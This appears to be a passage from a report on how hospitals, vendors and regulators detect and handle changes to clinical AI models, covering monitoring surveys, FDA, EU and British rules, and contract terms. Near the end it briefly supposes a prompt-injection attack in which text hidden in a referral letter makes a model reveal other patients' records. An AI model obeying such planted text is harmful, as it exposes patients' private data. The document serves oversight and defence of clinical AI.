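Small hospitals have fewer staff and fewer patient outcomes. A hospital that discharges 100 patients a month would need ten months to estimate an intercept as precisely as the example hospital does in one. It can't use another hospital's correction, because its patients differ, but it can share the work of detecting vendor changes. If ten hospitals use the same model version through the same service, one set of repeated tests can detect changes for all of them. Each hospital would still have to test its own prompt and records.

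### How many hospitals monitor

Chang and colleagues found that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use, and 58% did so for all or most models. Another 18% didn't know whether they did any. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of adopting hospitals monitored their models. Its other evaluation figures are within about one percentage point of the government figures that Chang and colleagues report, so it is probably using the same answers but counting only hospitals that evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

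The 58% figure probably overstates how many hospitals would notice a change in time. The survey did not measure how well or how often they monitored, and about half of the hospitals did not respond. In the interview study, an informatics chief recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and then decided to check "at least once a year". A yearly check could miss a vendor's update for months. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) found that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

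The survey also covers only predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* studied generative tools but measured hospitals' experience of evaluation by what they did with predictive models. These surveys therefore provide little evidence of how many hospitals monitor language models, which Richwine and colleagues found were more widespread than predictive models by 2025.

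According to *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025), local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. Hospitals that buy their models are less likely to evaluate them locally, even though they depend more on outside developers' decisions.

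### Updating too often or too late

Every update can introduce new errors, which is a reason to update rarely. Guan and colleagues write that too much retraining makes a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay. In the lung-transplant study, the model became unstable because it was refitted on each quarter's few deaths, and its predictions ended up almost unrelated to risk.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system provides an example of the second cause. It used an algorithm to identify cancer patients who were likely to die and remind their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. A routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News that the algorithm had failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times. Prompted conversations might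 have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy, though nobody knows how many conversations would have taken place.

The two dangers call for caution at different stages. The transplant models went wrong because analysts rebuilt them on too little data. At Penn, temporarily lowering the threshold might have kept the reminders coming without any change to the model, though it would have led to some extra conversations. In the readmission example, leaving the vendor's fault in place during a two-month investigation causes 44 avoidable readmissions. If the nurses call the 400 highest-scoring patients in the meantime, the delay causes none, and the analysts can wait for enough outcomes to choose the right correction.

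That argument is weaker where containment depends on extra work. Clinicians who check every draft against a recording will tire or fall behind, and a clinic can't double its reviewing for long. The hospital should set an end date for such measures and decide in advance whether, if the investigation is still open then, it will limit the system to fewer users, switch to a tested fallback or stop using any system.

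## What vendors and regulators must do about changes

A hospital can plan for a vendor's update only if it hears in time. Whether anyone has to tell the hospital depends largely on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it does, most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells the finished product, even when another company supplies the language model inside. Many clinical uses of language models probably fall outside US device law, so very few duties apply to them.

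### Language models outside US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software as a device merely because it contains AI, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. What counts is the software's purpose. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for administrative work such as billing and scheduling, and much of the software that stores and displays patient records. It also excludes decision support that meets four conditions:

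1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software.

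Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support as uses that may fall outside the FDA's remit. These uses probably include many AI scribes and chart summarisers. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to re-examine documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

The readmission system is a borderline case. It reads only notes and advises nurses, but it would probably fail the fourth condition because a bare probability of 22% gives a nurse nothing to review. If it also listed the findings behind each score, it might pass. The vendor of an excluded system can replace the model without the FDA's permission, and device law doesn't require the vendor to tell its customers.

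### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA agrees that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It records smaller changes in its own quality system.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the same Act, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA had accepted some as early as 2020. The FDA's guidance on PCCPs for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, describes three parts of a plan. The last column below shows what each part might contain if the readmission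 system were a device.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, specific enough to test | A new intercept for each hospital, at most twice a year |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and how the update reaches users | Fit the intercept on patients who got no call. Release it if O:E is between 0.85 and 1.15 in the next 1,800 such patients. Tell the hospital the date and the new value |
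| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, and how the tests limit the risks | Successful calls lower the readmission rate, so an intercept fitted to all patients could stop the calls |

With the risks in the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated system would fail this test by chance about 6% of the time. The manufacturer would then have to keep the old intercept.

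A plan can cover improvements in accuracy, new kinds of input (such as images from another company's scanner) and limited extensions, such as tuning for a particular patient group. The device has to keep its intended use. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, and a manufacturer will generally need a new submission to change the plan itself. The statute also lets the FDA require notification if a device doesn't function as intended under its plan.

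Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are voluntary. They suit recalibration better than replacing a language model, because a manufacturer can specify a new intercept years ahead but can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. Hall Render raises the same difficulty for changes to prompts and retrieval.

### When another company changes the model

Covington reports that the FDA expects the device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies the foundation model. If the supplier replaces the model, the manufacturer must determine whether its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers the change, whether the change requires a new submission, or whether a record in its own files is enough.

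These options assume that the manufacturer decides when a change happens. If the supplier updates a hosted model overnight, clinicians may be using the changed device before the manufacturer has tested it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) also points out that the FDA's quality system rules require new verification when a design changes after release, but a generative system's performance can drift without a design change.

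Those rules do give manufacturers a reason to demand notice of suppliers' changes. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Where applicable, the standard calls for a written agreement that suppliers will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether their product meets the agreed requirements. But the agreement is between the supplier and the manufacturer, so the hospital may still not learn of a change.

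### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper on these problems, open for comment from 18 August to 19 October 2026. The FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, since the key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar FDA paper in 2019.

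The FDA is considering a grid that rates each function by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Before sale, the manufacturer would test the finished device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example with a shadow run. After sale, Crowell & Moring describe three possible kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmarks against fixed pass marks
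- having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model

Performance can drift because the vendor changes the model or because the patient population changes. Repeating a fixed benchmark can reveal only a vendor change. Clinician review can detect either cause, but it can't separate them unless the reviewers also compare model versions. Monitoring rules would therefore need to require more than one monitoring method.

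Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes after sale, from a note in the manufacturer's files to FDA authorisation before the change is made. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model, and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

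One proposal is a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers could cite. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a file could include the developer's commitments to announce updates. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The commitments would also do little for hospitals that can't read them because the file is confidential.

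The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is strong for vendor changes but weaker for population changes, because the hospital knows when it has taken over a clinic or changed its note template, and it usually has the outcome data.

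The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid as a guide to risk and evidence, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and then to increase duties gradually with risk. Otherwise, it argues, manufacturers will design products to fall just inside a category with lighter duties. It also asks for examples of when a shadow run is sufficient evidence.

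Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, favours another idea in the paper, accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. A study before launch tests one version of the model on one population, so it can't reveal later changes in either. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. The trade protects patients only if someone monitors the device and can stop its use when the results are bad.

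An earlier FDA request, on measuring AI devices in real use, revealed disagreement about who should do that work. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the measuring, and device companies wanted no new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the companies' argument that the quality system rules are enough. Lenz's objection applies here too, because a supplier's unannounced update may not start the manufacturer's process.

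The American Hospital Association suggested that manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans for clearance, according to 24x7. It also asked the FDA to apply any new standards only to AI-enabled medical devices. That would spare hospitals some paperwork, but nobody would have to monitor the AI scribes and summarisers that fall outside device law.

Any new rules would immediately affect few products. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, a supervised system with a language model, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both can be right, since a cleared device may not be on sale.

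### ECRI's work with the FDA

In November 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, is looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and some have begun to arrive.

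Data from many hospitals could help to distinguish vendor changes from changes in patients or records. If a device gets worse on the same day at every hospital using one version, a vendor change is likely. If it gets worse at only one, it makes sense to check the patients or records there first. This works only if the hospitals log versions in the same way, and a gradual rollout would make the pattern harder to see. Incident reports alone won't be enough, because a clinician can report a wrong summary but can't see that risks of 20% have become risks of 33%.

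### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software intended for diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. It lacks the US exclusion for decision support that a clinician can review, so it probably covers more clinical language models than US law does.

Manufacturers must actively and systematically collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Their surveillance plans must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. The duty to collect data covers changes in the patient population that make a device less accurate, but the regulation doesn't require a calibration check at each hospital.

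Most clinical decision software also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer must tell this body about any substantial changes it plans. For the highest-risk devices, the body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. Hospitals get a formal safety notice if the manufacturer takes corrective action on devices already in use, but they have no general right to hear about every update.

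Some older devices can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if the manufacturer does not significantly change their design or purpose. Adding a language model to such a device could end this extension.

Anyone, including a hospital, who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that wants to rewrite a device's prompt or correct its probabilities should therefore get the manufacturer's agreement first. Hospitals may build devices for their own use under lighter rules, provided they review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

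The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that contain AI and must be assessed by a notified body. These devices need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the intended purpose, or one that affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

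The Act also comes closest to covering both causes of drift. The provider must monitor performance throughout the system's life and have a written agreement with component suppliers that covers the information and technical access the provider needs. The hospital must monitor the system according to the system's instructions, report risks to the provider and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

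The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, nobody has to comply yet in December 2026.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. They must keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models. The Act sets no notice period for model changes, so a developer can update the documentation and the model on the same day.

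### Great Britain

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. Stronger monitoring rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, look for trends and report serious incidents. As in the EU, these duties cover population changes that make a device less safe, but the manufacturer decides how to look for them.

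Manufacturers of devices that need outside certification must tell their approved body about substantial changes. Some software is in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares compliance itself and no outside body reviews updates. The British, US and Canadian regulators have jointly published principles on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but these are not binding.

Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the views of the British regulator's working group, recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. These criteria help a manufacturer decide how urgently to act, if it has enough data from each hospital to detect the drift.

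In England, hospitals also have duties under an NHS standard, DCB0160, which requires organisations that deploy health software to manage its clinical risks during use and when it changes, whether or not the software is a medical device. The standard doesn't require calibration charts or reruns of stored cases, so a hospital could have a complete safety file and still miss a change to a vendor's model.

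### Where nobody has to act

The table applies the two tests to each regime. It covers device and AI rules and the NHS standard. It omits the general law of negligence, which mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

| Regime | Must anyone tell the hospital about a vendor change? | Must anyone watch for a population change? |
|---|---|---|
| US, medical device | Only if the device's own plan or conditions require it | No general duty to track performance; the manufacturer must handle complaints and report serious harm |
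| US, software outside device law | No | No |
| EU, medical device | No general duty; the notified body hears about substantial changes | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, once its device duties apply | No fixed notice period | The provider and, in part, the hospital |
| Great Britain, medical device | No general duty | The manufacturer and, in England, the hospital through its safety process |

The clearest gap in the rules concerns AI scribes and chart summarisers in US hospitals that fall outside device law. The vendor can replace the model without notice, and the hospital has no duty under device law to check whether the new model omits more than the old one. Richwine and colleagues found that about three-quarters of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, so this gap probably affects more systems than the device rules do.

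Monitoring can also fail when the manufacturer is responsible for it but lacks the data. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size use one device, and better home care halves readmissions at one of them. That hospital's ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E) falls from 1 to 0.5, while the ratio for all 100 together falls only to 0.995. The manufacturer could miss the change even if it follows a reasonable surveillance plan. The hospital has the outcome data that would reveal the problem, but US device law doesn't require it to analyse them.

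Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to supply monitoring tools. HAI's tool compares a radiology model's answer with those of five other models and needs no access to the internals of the vendor's model. Vendor-supplied tools would help hospitals with few data scientists, but a vendor that supplies both the model and the monitor can change both, so the hospital should keep some test cases of its own.

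### Contract terms that close the gaps

Until the law changes, a hospital can ask its vendor to accept the missing duties by contract. Hall Render advises companies that depend on another firm's model to review their contract terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incidents and contingency plans. The terms below follow that advice and are specific enough for a hospital to check whether the vendor complies.

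| Term | What the vendor promises | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months for planned changes, including changes to system prompts, settings and filters; the same day for emergencies | To schedule tests and prepare a fallback |
| Pinned version | To serve a named version unchanged until a stated date | To keep its correction and threshold valid |
| Overlap | To keep both versions available for three months | To run both on current patients |
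| Access for testing | To allow reruns of stored cases, in a test copy if the product has no API | To detect changes that nobody announced |
| Shared logs | To record inputs, outputs and an identifier that changes with any part of the configuration | To know which version gave each answer |

The three months come from the readmission example, in which a new correction takes about two months of data and a few weeks of review. According to Keyes, some of Stanford's older models were due to lose support in less than three months. A small hospital would need most of a year, which few vendors would agree to, but it could instead ask for enough time to run both versions on its stored notes and calculate the stopgap correction.

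A pinned version needs a careful definition. Moving a model to different chips may change a few answers even when the weights stay the same, so a vendor can't promise identical text. It could promise that the system's answers on a reference set will disagree with its earlier answers no more often than answers from repeated runs of one version disagree with each other. The hospital would measure that run-to-run rate before signing. The promise would also cover server faults like Anthropic's routing error.

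Hospitals often buy AI tools from a company that doesn't control the model. A records vendor can't guarantee three months' notice of a model change if its own supplier gives it only one month, so each contract in the chain has to contain the same promises. A small hospital has little power to negotiate this alone, but a group of hospitals that buy together could ask for one set of terms.

Contracts should also cover population changes, because the vendor can't see them itself. The hospital could promise to tell the vendor about new clinics, note templates and laboratory codes, and to share O:E ratios without patients' names. In return, the vendor could tell every customer when one of them finds a fault that might affect the others.

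### Why vendors want to change models quickly

Vendors have good reasons to resist long notice periods. If someone discovers that text hidden in a referral letter can make a model reveal other patients' records, giving three months' notice of the fix would leave patients exposed and could alert attackers. A fault that corrupts answers, as Anthropic's did, also needs to be fixed quickly.

Vendors also have to pay to keep old versions running. They reserve chips for each one, maintain its software and test security fixes on it, even if only a few customers still use it. And updates can help clinicians. Many of the rheumatologists at UCSF found their scribe's drafts better organised after an update. A hospital that insists on a pinned version may keep an inferior model for months.

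Vendors concerned about the cost of overlap should charge for it rather than refuse it. The fee may be worth paying, because a shadow run takes far less of physicians' time than comparing separate groups of patients.

Security is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to live use. A contract can let the vendor withdraw an unsafe version from patient care at once, tell the hospital the same day, and share the technical details when they can no longer help an attacker. The vendor would then keep the old version for three months in a closed test environment that accepts only notes the hospital has checked. Staff could run stored and current notes through it to measure the old version's error rate on current patients without exposing anyone to the flaw.
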